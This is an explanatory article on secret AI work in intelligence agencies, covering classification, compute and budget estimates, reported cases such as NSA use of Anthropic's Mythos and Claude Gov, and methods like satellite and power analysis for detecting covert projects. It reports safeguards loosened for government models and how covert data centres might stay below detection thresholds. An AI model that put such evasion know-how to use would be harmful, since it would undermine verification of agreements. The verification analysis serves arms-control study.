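# Secret AI Programmes in Intelligence Agencies and What They Mean for Coordination and Regulation

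## What is a secret AI programme?

A secret AI programme is work on artificial intelligence, by a state or on its behalf, whose existence, size or capabilities the state does not disclose to the public. Intelligence agencies, the branches of government that intercept communications, run informants and study satellite images, are the most likely to do such work. They collect far more text, speech and imagery than their staff could review, and they have legal powers to hide what they do with it.

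Most of that secrecy is old and unrelated to AI. It has become a problem for AI policy because regulators cannot inspect systems they do not know about. A state that can build powerful systems in secret could also sign a slowdown agreement (a deal between states to limit the pace or scale of AI development) and ignore it.

### How governments keep work secret

Classification is the formal marking of information that only authorised people may see. In the United States, the White House's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets the rules. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on whether they expect its disclosure to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. They may classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, a limit that matters when a private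 company does the work. They may not classify basic research with no clear link to national security, or use classification to hide a violation of law. Other states have their own classification levels, and many publish less about them.

A security clearance is a government's finding that a person is eligible to see classified material up to a given level. To see any of it, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", so two officials with the same clearance may not know about each other's projects.

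Compartmented programmes restrict access further, with extra controls such as polygraph tests and cover stories. The Pentagon calls its programmes special access programs, and the intelligence agencies have a close equivalent called controlled access programs. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a research group that has long followed government secrecy, explained how the Pentagon's programmes differ in sensitivity. Officials may admit that an "acknowledged" programme exists. The existence of an "unacknowledged" programme is secret, but the Pentagon must still report it to Congress. Only eight senior members of the congressional defence committees may learn of a "waived" programme.

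A classified network is a government computer network cut off from the public internet and open only to people with a clearance. Staff cannot visit a chatbot's website from such a network, so somebody has to install a copy of the model inside it or connect a data centre built for the purpose. US law treats these networks as national security systems, a wider category that the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* summarises as any federal information system that involves intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic eavesdropping and code-breaking, chairs the committee that sets security rules for these systems, under a June 2026 memorandum described in *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*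 (Hernandez, 2026).

Congress approves the intelligence agencies' budgets, but the public sees little beyond the totals. The National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA, the NSA and other agencies, received $78.1 billion for fiscal year 2026, and a separate military programme received about $31 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its 2027 request in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and ruled out releasing any other classified figure from that budget. The totals include spending on AI, but outsiders cannot tell from them how much.

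### Models and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. US intelligence guidance, quoted by the House Republican Policy Committee, ties the term to performance on "widely accepted publicly available benchmarks" (standard tests) or on similar assessments. A secret model has no public scores, though its owners could run the same tests in private.

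Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data while computers adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips working together for weeks or months. Running one copy of the finished model takes only a handful, though the cost grows with the number of users. The same chips can generally do both jobs, so an observer outside a data centre cannot tell which one its chips are doing.

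Computing capacity, or compute, is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Peak operations are an imperfect guide to how well chips run models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its 8-bit compute over the same period.

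For scale, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million were in operation. Those totals are already out of date, since Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

Recent American documents may use a different term for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies need not revise older regulations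 or contracts. Statutes still use the old term, but the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress. A search of recent agency papers for "artificial intelligence" may therefore miss much of the relevant material. Readers could also easily confuse the new term with "superintelligence", which researchers have long used for hypothetical machines that surpass people at everything. According to Eastern Eye, the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump put under the director of national intelligence is a task force for coordinating federal policy and dealings with AI companies.

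### Five things that go by one name

People use the same term, "secret government AI", for activities that differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more, and differ even more in what they would mean for other states.

| Activity | Chips (H100e) | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret use of a commercial model | Tens to thousands | Tens | Millions to tens of millions of dollars |
| Commercial model adapted for classified work | Hundreds to thousands | Tens to hundreds | Tens of millions |
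| Agency trains its own frontier model | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Thousands | Billions to tens of billions |
| Undisclosed state direction of a developer | None beyond the developer's own | Tens | Millions or less |
| Covert project that breaks an agreement | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Hundreds to thousands | Hundreds of millions to billions |

These figures are inferences, accurate to within a factor of ten at best. The cost figures are based on what companies pay for chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went from roughly 400,000 H100e to 1.7 million during 2025. Press reports put its cloud bill for that year at $16 billion, or around $15,000 for a year's use of one H100e. The price can be several times higher, since OpenAI's rival Anthropic later agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for about 300,000 H100e plus part of a second site. The staff figures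 are even less certain, because leading developers employ thousands of people but many of them sell and support products, which an agency would not need to do.

**Secret use of a commercial model.** An agency buys access to a model that other customers can also buy, but keeps secret its purpose, the targets, the data and the decisions the model informs. The developer has already paid for the training, so the agency pays only to run copies for its analysts and for engineers with security clearances who can make the model work on a classified network.

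**A secret programme may adapt a commercial model for classified work.** The developer or the agency might train the model further on classified material, or loosen the restrictions that make the public version refuse questions about weapons or hacking. Further training usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. Outsiders cannot test the result, and the parent model's published scores no longer quite apply to it.

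**An agency training its own frontier model** would be taking on a much larger project, and the compute required keeps growing. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year of spending at the later rate would take about half the National Intelligence Program's budget. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because Anthropic's spending includes running models for its customers, but even a tenth of that sum would take a twentieth of the budget. The agency would also have to compete for chips with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch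 AI.

**Undisclosed state direction of a private developer.** Instead of acquiring its own chips, a government can direct a company that has them. Officials might ask the company to delay a release, build a particular capability, or hand over a model months before the public gets it, and to keep the request secret. This takes a few officials and some leverage, and it requires no new building that satellites could photograph. The United States already has an open form of this involvement. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) summarises a June 2026 order under which the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process to test their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to those models under a voluntary framework, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The arrangement is public but the tests are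 secret, so the line between cooperation and hidden direction can be blurred in practice.

A covert project is AI development that a state hides to break or evade an agreement it has joined. No covert project can yet break or evade a slowdown agreement, because states have not concluded one. The size a future project would need depends on what the agreement allowed. If the limits were tight, a modest project could pull ahead of everyone who obeyed them. A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents, as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2023, would be 0.5% of the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The state would also have to pay for concealment, and any engineer it hired could reveal the project.

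Of these five, the covert project matters most to a slowdown. An agency that secretly uses a commercial model may gain a lot, but the model already exists, and rival states can judge roughly what it can do. A covert project adds capability that the other parties gave up on the understanding that everyone would. A government that suspects another of running such a project has a reason to cheat too, or to refuse the deal in the first place. A programme can also change category while its hardware stays the same. An agency that lawfully trains its own model today would be running a covert project if its government signed a ban on such training and the agency continued without declaring it. A government could also switch some of the chips in a data centre from running commercial models for its analysts to training.

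Outsiders know most about the secret use of commercial models, mainly because it involves a seller. Companies like to announce government customers, procurement offices publish notices, and employees sometimes object in public. A state laboratory with no outside supplier would leave less public evidence, and a covert project would have people assigned to prevent it from leaving any.

### On the record, reported, inferred

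Claims about secret programmes therefore need to be sorted by how anyone could know them. A claim is **on the record** when it rests on a law, an official document, a court filing, a company's own statement, or an official speaking by name. Such a claim can be attributed, but it may still be false or incomplete, because governments sometimes mislead and readers may learn almost nothing from an accurate budget total. A claim is **reported from unnamed sources** when journalists rely on people they do not identify. Some of the most important facts about intelligence agencies first came out this way, but the reader has to trust the reporter's judgement of the source, who may have seen only one compartment or may want to exaggerate a rival's programme to protect a budget. A claim is **inferred** when an outsider draws it from other facts, such as electricity use, chip purchases, job advertisements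 or what the technology makes possible.

A single figure can involve more than one grade of evidence. OpenAI has said on the record that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI inferred the figure of 1.7 million H100e from that capacity and from assumptions about the mix of chips. This is about as good as outside estimates get, and OpenAI wanted the number known.

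Official silence is weak evidence about whether an agency has an unacknowledged AI programme, because the agency would give a reporter the same answer either way. The claim that no agency has trained its own frontier model can therefore be, at best, an inference from the chips, money and people such a project would need.

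## What is publicly known about AI inside intelligence agencies?

Most of what outsiders know about AI inside intelligence agencies concerns the United States. American officials talk about it at conferences, companies advertise their products for spies, and former employees speak to reporters. Even so, information about the best-known American case comes largely from anonymous sources.

### The NSA and Mythos

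In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic gave it to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted two unnamed people who said the NSA was also using it, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had been trying since February to drop Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of Claude, the company's main family of models. Reuters repeated the claim in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

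By June the claim had much better support. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) recounts that a journalist at The Economist then passed on a US official's view that Warner had misunderstood. According to the official, NSA staff had been running an authorised test of internal networks to find weaknesses before an attacker did. The two accounts differ on what Rudd meant, but in both of them somebody had used Mythos against the government's own systems. That point is close to being on the record, since Warner spoke publicly and named Rudd as his source.

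The evidence for offensive use is weaker and comes from a Financial Times report, which TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarise. The newspaper reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help staff use and customise Mythos, and that the agency was using the model for offensive cyber operations, that is, breaking into other people's networks. It was unclear whether anyone had used the model in a live operation or whether the engineers had taken part in one. One person close to the arrangement said that Mythos would be useful against foreign adversaries, but that claim concerns only what the model could do. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

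Most of this counts as secret use of a commercial model. The engineers' work might also count as adaptation for classified work, depending on what "customise" means. They may only have written instructions for the model and connected it to the agency's tools. If they changed its weights through further training, the NSA would have a different model from everyone else's.

The agency also needed permission to keep using Anthropic's models. In June the administration imposed export controls on the company's newest models, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a later version, according to two people who spoke to Defense One. One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The administration soon let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and was preparing to lift the controls by July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export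 controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Anthropic had removed some cybersecurity safeguards from Mythos 5 that it kept in Fable 5, the version for general release. The NSA therefore had a less restricted model than the public, as did the other organisations Anthropic had vetted.

### Moving commercial models onto classified networks

General Rudd also leads Cyber Command, the part of the US military that conducts cyber operations. He has set up a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command to work out how to run models from OpenAI, Google and others safely on the most highly classified networks. *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, published by The Decoder, summarises a Politico story about the task force based on three unnamed sources. A Cyber Command officer leads the group, and most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. The NSA's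 website now calls the centre the SI Security Center and describes its field as stopping AI systems from learning, doing or revealing the wrong thing.

Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, described a related effort in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He said its infrastructure lets operators swap one model for another regardless of who made it, including open-source models from China. Anyone can download such a model and run it without telling the developer. An agency that did so would have no contract with the developer and no company engineers on site, so journalists would have much less to find.

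The NSA is also reorganising itself around five "mission centres", one of them for AI. The Washington Post first reported this in September 2026, and Infobae published a Spanish version, *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). The other main account is Matishak's *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (2026). The Post and Matishak both rely on unnamed current and former officials, and both report that the centres should be fully working by January 2027. The NSA did not respond to either. Matishak reported that the centres would replace the existing directorates and that the agency had already chosen a head for the AI centre, but the Post's sources were unsure on both points.

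The Post's sources also described "Ask Mary", a new AI tool on NSA desktop computers, and a proposed budget increase of several billion dollars for computing and information technology. The story does not identify the model behind Ask Mary. The proposed increase is about the minimum an agency would need to train its own frontier model, but the NSA is thought to employ more than 30,000 people and could easily spend the money on storage, networks and running commercial models for all of them. The NSA's budget is secret, so outsiders cannot check how the money would be used.

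NSA officials say less when they speak under their own names. Timothy Haugh, a former director, said the agency had worked with AI and machine learning for decades (GovCIO, *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats*). David Imbordino, who runs the agency's cybersecurity directorate, hopes AI will help analysts find what matters in large volumes of data (ExecutiveBiz, 2026). The deputy director has said the agency wants access to "all" AI models for the government's voluntary testing programme, but did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

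### The CIA and the government versions of chatbots

The CIA has said more publicly. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave a speech that Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) called a rare public glimpse of the agency's AI work. Ellis said that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. Over the next few years, the agency plans to give analysts AI "co-workers" to help draft and edit judgements and check them against its standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, within a decade.

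All of this is on the record, but outsiders can learn little from the figure of 300, because a "project" could be anything from a translation script to a system that every analyst uses. Ellis said the CIA would buy models from several vendors because it could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. He told a conference that officers already had advanced models by September, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. The agency has also opened an office to deal with companies, and it has begun talks with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, according to ExecutiveBiz.

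Describing an AI tool as "built by the agency" can easily mislead, because the underlying models may come from companies. In 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, an older chatbot that the CIA had developed to summarise unclassified and commercially available material. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports, citing Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, that Osiris ran on several companies' models. The CIA had written the software around them. Mulchandani would not name the companies or say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks.

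Software of this sort is often called a wrapper. In mid-2025, Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* reported that many agencies insisted on building their own wrappers and often ended up far behind the latest public models. Katrina Mulligan, a former intelligence official who led OpenAI's work with national security agencies, said adoption had been slower than it should be.

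The same article is the best public account of Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers that Anthropic announced in June 2025. Developers make such versions through further training, known as fine-tuning. The public Claude might refuse to handle a document with classified markings because it could have been leaked. Anthropic trained Claude Gov not to refuse such documents, and improved its command of languages and dialects that government users need. Such models usually run on classified networks.

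Claude Gov is the clearest example of a commercial model adapted for classified work, and Anthropic has confirmed on the record that it exists. Hindustan Times reported, without citing a source, that every American intelligence agency was widely using Claude Gov models alongside rival companies' models. That may no longer be true, because President Trump has since told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. The newspaper also reported that agencies were building "agentic models" of their own. The rest of the article is about agencies relying on companies' models, so this probably means building more software around those models, though it could also mean training new ones.

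Other agencies have shown similar ambitions. The chief AI officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the military, said in August 2026 that the agency is connecting its ChatDIA tool to outside applications and plans to build agents. The most unusual public example comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. In December 2023 it asked for proposals for a completely new type of generative model that would answer spoken or written questions about its imagery. One of its directors told Bajak that existing models did not "understand the basics of geography", which was why it wanted a new one. Such a model might contain a lot of secret data, but it would be specialised and much smaller than a frontier model.

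### Britain, Israel, France and Russia

Britain's intelligence services seem to have followed the American approach on a smaller scale. An unnamed British source told Hindustan Times that everyone in the country's intelligence community had access to a language model cleared for top-secret material. The source did not name the model but called the services "very, very fast followers" of frontier models, which suggests that they use or adapt models built by others. The services also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds reliable documents and passes them to the model, making it less likely to invent an answer. Richard Carter of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, said that engineers at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, were "naturally quite sceptical" about new technology.

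The NSA's British counterparts have said that they also have access to Mythos, through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, according to Axios, which did not identify who said so. They may only be helping to test the model, not using it for intelligence work.

The evidence on Israel comes from journalists and covers the armed forces as a whole, without separating out intelligence units. +972 Magazine reported in January 2025 that the Israeli military's use of GPT-4, a commercial language model that was then OpenAI's most advanced, had risen 20-fold after the start of the war in Gaza. Usage could still be modest if it started from a low level. The figure also does not cover any systems that intelligence units have built themselves.

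France has a domestic supplier in Mistral, the leading European AI company, which has a partnership with AMIAD, the French military's AI agency. One of Mistral's models, Saba, is trained on data from the Middle East and South Asia and is particularly good at Arabic and Tamil. That would be useful to a spy agency, but also to commercial customers, and the partnership does not show that France's intelligence services use Saba. Hindustan Times reported that Mistral was thought to have shown potential clients a system in which separate AI agents handle satellite images, voice intercepts and other streams of information, but a demonstration is weak evidence that anyone bought it.

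American officials have warned about Russia but given very little detail. Ellis named it in September 2026 as one of four main state cyber threats and said that AI had made such countries' operations much faster. A month later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, listed Russia among the adversaries with "significant technical capability", in an interview reported by Frudd (2026) in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*. Neither described a particular Russian system, so their remarks, though on the record, are not enough to place Russia in the five-part scheme.

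### China

China discloses its ambitions for AI much more readily than how its security services use it. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) traces artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, through official plans from 2017 to August 2025. Beijing's city government and two national ministries have backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a laboratory devoted to AGI, since 2020. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn breakthroughs into working products.

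These plans are public, and the institute operates openly. Johnson infers from the plans' official wording that the Communist Party now treats AGI as a top priority, but many other analysts think Beijing mainly wants to spread existing AI through the economy. Johnson may well be right, but Johnson does not describe a secret laboratory, and a government can pursue AGI seriously without one.

Purchase records reveal more about the armed forces. In June 2026, the New York Times reported, based on procurement documents, that the People's Liberation Army had sought advanced Nvidia chips both before and after the United States restricted their export. The army planned to use the chips in units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. It was also using a growing share of processors from the Chinese company Huawei. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI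 Export Controls on China* (2026) summarises the findings. Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), is a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls on chip sales to China.

Such records are good evidence that a military unit wanted chips. They do not show whether the unit used the chips to train AI models, run them or do ordinary scientific computing. FDD also does not give the number of chips, and a few hundred would mean something very different from a hundred thousand.

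The evidence about the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, is more indirect. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a China-linked operation had used Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and to try to recruit them as spies, according to Frudd. Frudd's article first appeared in the Epoch Times, which fiercely opposes the Chinese government, but the finding is Anthropic's. Recruiting spies is the kind of work the ministry does, though "China-linked" could also mean the army, the police or a contractor. If the ministry was responsible, it was secretly using an American commercial model. Anthropic also reported that Iran had used its models to track US Navy ships.

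American officials and experts have openly acknowledged how little they know about AI in China. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, said in mid-2025 that there was "a huge gap" in understanding of how far China had used DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer's model, for military and intelligence purposes. Senator Warner said that American spies had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and had barely penetrated its technology companies. The CIA has since doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, according to Ellis. A public warning issued in September 2026 and listed in the NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American frontier models, which means training their own models on the American models' output. The announcement did not mention a state laboratory.

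None of these plans, purchase records or public warnings documents a secret Chinese state project to build a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that no such project exists, given Warner's view of American spying. A US agency that discovered one might well keep the discovery secret to protect its source.

### Why commercial models dominate the record

None of the main cases in the table involves an agency training its own frontier model, a state secretly directing a developer, or a covert project to evade an agreement.

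| Country | Case | Kind of programme | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mythos at the NSA | Secret use of a commercial model, possibly adapted | Reported; partly supported on the record |
| United States | NSA and Cyber Command task force | Commercial models for classified networks | Reported |
| United States | Claude Gov | Commercial model adapted for classified work | On the record |
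| United States | Osiris | Agency software around commercial models | On the record |
| United States | Geospatial agency's imagery model | Specialised model made for an agency | On the record, as a request for proposals |
| Britain | Top-secret language models | Probably commercial models, used or adapted | Reported; kind inferred |
| Israel | GPT-4 in the armed forces | Use of a commercial model | Reported |
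| France | Mistral and the military AI agency | Work with a commercial developer | Reported |
| China | Chips for military units | Unknown | Procurement records, as reported by the press |
| China | Claude in attempts to recruit spies | Secret use of a commercial model | Anthropic's statement; ministry's role inferred |

The simplest explanation is that companies make the best models and agencies would rather buy them than spend billions building their own. The NSA's behaviour fits this, because an agency with its own equivalent of Mythos would have had little reason to bring in engineers from a company that its parent department was trying to drop. This argument is fairly strong but not conclusive, because the NSA is large and compartmented, and the people who wanted Mythos might not have known about another team's model.

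The pattern also partly reflects which cases become public, which is more likely when a company is selling the system. Reporters learned about Mythos at the NSA during a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic announced Claude Gov because it wanted customers. The CIA could discuss Osiris because it ran on unclassified data. Bajak called it an exception at a time when most of the agencies' experiments with generative AI were secret.

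Disclosure can also take years. In 2019 a contractor for the Defense Intelligence Agency used generative AI to write summaries of evidence about fentanyl trafficking, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The data was unclassified, and officials were proud enough of the operation to share its results with China, but the use of generative AI only became public when Bajak reported it in 2024. If an agency had trained a language model in 2024 on intercepted phone calls, it would have much stronger reasons to keep quiet, and outsiders might still not know.

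Because of secrecy, the public record is probably least reliable on small, specialised models. The NSA has worked for decades on AI such as voice recognition, and a few dozen engineers could train a modest language model on a few hundred chips without attracting attention. A frontier model would be much harder to hide, given the chips, electricity and staff it would need.

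## How do outsiders estimate the size of a secret programme?

A large AI programme needs money, chips, electricity, buildings and people. Outsiders look for traces of one of these and estimate the programme's size from them. Every method has large errors, but the errors differ, so an estimate is more credible when two methods give similar answers.

### Budgets

Both parts of the US intelligence budget grew in fiscal year 2026. The National Intelligence Program rose from $73.3 billion to $78.1 billion. The Military Intelligence Program rose from $27.8 billion to $30.9 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. A 2007 law requires the director of national intelligence to publish the national total within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, according to ODNI's *IC Budget*. No statute requires the Pentagon to publish the military total,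 but it has released totals going back to 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

The 2027 request for the national programme was $81.9 billion, the same as the 2026 request. The request for the military programme was $50.0 billion, 62% more than Congress had just given it. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* attributes the total only to the secretary's "strategic priorities". The extra $19 billion could pay for many AI chips or for satellites, and Congress might refuse it.

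To estimate the size of an AI programme from a total budget, an analyst has to guess what share of the money goes on AI. A leak in 2013 showed how poor such guesses can be. The Washington Post published parts of that year's itemised budget request, which Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. The total of $52.6 billion was already public, but the breakdown was not. People who had long assumed that the NSA was the largest agency were surprised to learn that the CIA had requested $14.7 billion and the NSA $10.8 billion. A later Post story from the same documents described a $79.7 million NSA research programme that included work on a quantum computer for breaking codes. Nobody could have inferred that programme from the total, since it made up only 0.15% of the budget. At the rental price of about $15,000 per H100e mentioned earlier, the same sum would now rent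 roughly 5,000 H100e for a year.

A published total for intelligence spending is far too high to be much use as a ceiling on the size of a secret programme. It can also be too low, because the programme might draw on the ordinary defence budget or on the money of a private developer that pays for the training itself. The method hardly works for China, which publishes no comparable total.

### Contracts, tenders and job advertisements

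Government buyers usually have to describe what they want, and analysts can tally those descriptions. American agencies may classify their contracts, but losing bidders sometimes complain in public. In 2021, a formal protest by Microsoft revealed to reporters that the NSA had chosen Amazon for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Such a figure overstates spending on AI because it is the most the agency may spend over many years and also covers storage and ordinary computing.

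Researchers have used purchase records most systematically to study China's armed forces. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the military and state-owned arms companies had awarded in 2020. They estimated that the People's Liberation Army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They could see only the contracts that buyers had chosen to publish, so the estimate probably omits the most sensitive ones. But "AI-related" is a broad label, and the total can include the full price of a drone that has some image recognition.

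C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, made a narrower count of restricted Nvidia chips in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). It searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 of the chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. A state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform" from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The United States has barred the A100 from China since 2022. Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a naval design institute, invited bids for two data-centre chips and ten gaming cards to run a container terminal by remote control.

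These are tiny purchases, and most look like ordinary university computing, although C4ADS stresses that most of the buyers have ties to the government and defence industry. Sellers often buried the chips inside large orders for other equipment, and C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, so its total is a very low minimum. The records are better evidence of who is buying restricted chips, and through which resellers, than of how many they have.

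Job advertisements reveal the skills and clearance a post requires and where it is based. A run of vacancies for cleared engineers who can train models across thousands of chips would suggest a larger project than running a chatbot on a classified network. An analyst could use the vacancies to estimate the headcount, and from that the wage bill. The estimate could be too high, because contractors advertise posts for work they have not yet won, or too low, because a compartmented project can recruit quietly from people who already hold clearances.

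### Power, cooling and satellite images

A common rule of thumb is that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). This follows from Nvidia's specifications, since a server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use almost the same ratio in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which is about 140 MW for 100,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each.

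The power needed for a given amount of computing falls as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite performance per watt growing about 1.6 times a year, so two years of progress would cut the power for 100,000 H100e from 130 MW to about 50. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a slower rate, roughly 40% a year, and real sites have improved more slowly than either. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 110 MW per 100,000. The Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Anthropic's models, has 1.1 gigawatts for roughly 700,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI, or nearly 160 MW per 100,000. This is probably because companies keep older chips running and some choose cheap chips over efficient ones. An analyst who applied the 1.6 figure without allowing for this would overestimate how much computing a building of known power capacity contains.

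Outsiders first have to find the building, and cooling equipment is easier to spot in satellite images than computers are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes what data centres of different sizes would look like. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips (10,000 H100e) gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, but its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A data centre with 1,000 H100e needs only air-cooled chillers, which are also used on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has air conditioning like that of a small business.

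The threshold of about 10 MW is based on little testing. Koopmanschap and Barten took it from Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which looks for data centres in satellite pictures. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample. The sample included only four smaller sites, ranging from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, and the classifier missed them all. Intelligence agencies have better pictures than Clymer did, so they may be able to detect smaller sites.

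Another method is to look for data centres in electricity records, if outsiders can get them. A data centre draws nearly the same power at three in the morning as at noon, unlike most offices and shops. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and some factories also have flat loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A military site can also avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 ship and submarine reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

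The NSA has never hidden where its largest sites are, but it is hard for outsiders to know what they contain. Its data centre at Bluffdale, Utah, opened around 2014 with 65 MW of electrical capacity. A supercomputing centre at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, was to have about 60 MW, according to Pentagon plans from the same period. Together they could power nearly 100,000 H100s, or more H100-equivalents with newer chips. But the NSA built the Utah site before the AI boom, largely to store and process data, and racks of AI chips need much denser power and cooling than racks of disks. The two sites could hold anywhere from a few hundred to around 100,000 AI chips. Satellite images might show the agency adding cooling equipment, but they probably wouldn't show it replacing old computers with AI chips within the same power limit.

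An estimate based on a known site's power supply is usually too high, because it gives the most AI chips the site could hold. Scher and Thiergart quote an estimate that non-AI work used more than 80% of data-centre power in 2024. An estimate for a whole country is usually too low, because it counts only the sites that somebody has found. Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest AI data centres, drawn from satellite images, permits and company documents, covered only 15% of the world's AI chips when Koopmanschap and Barten checked it. Most of the rest were in smaller sites that Epoch AI had not tried to map.

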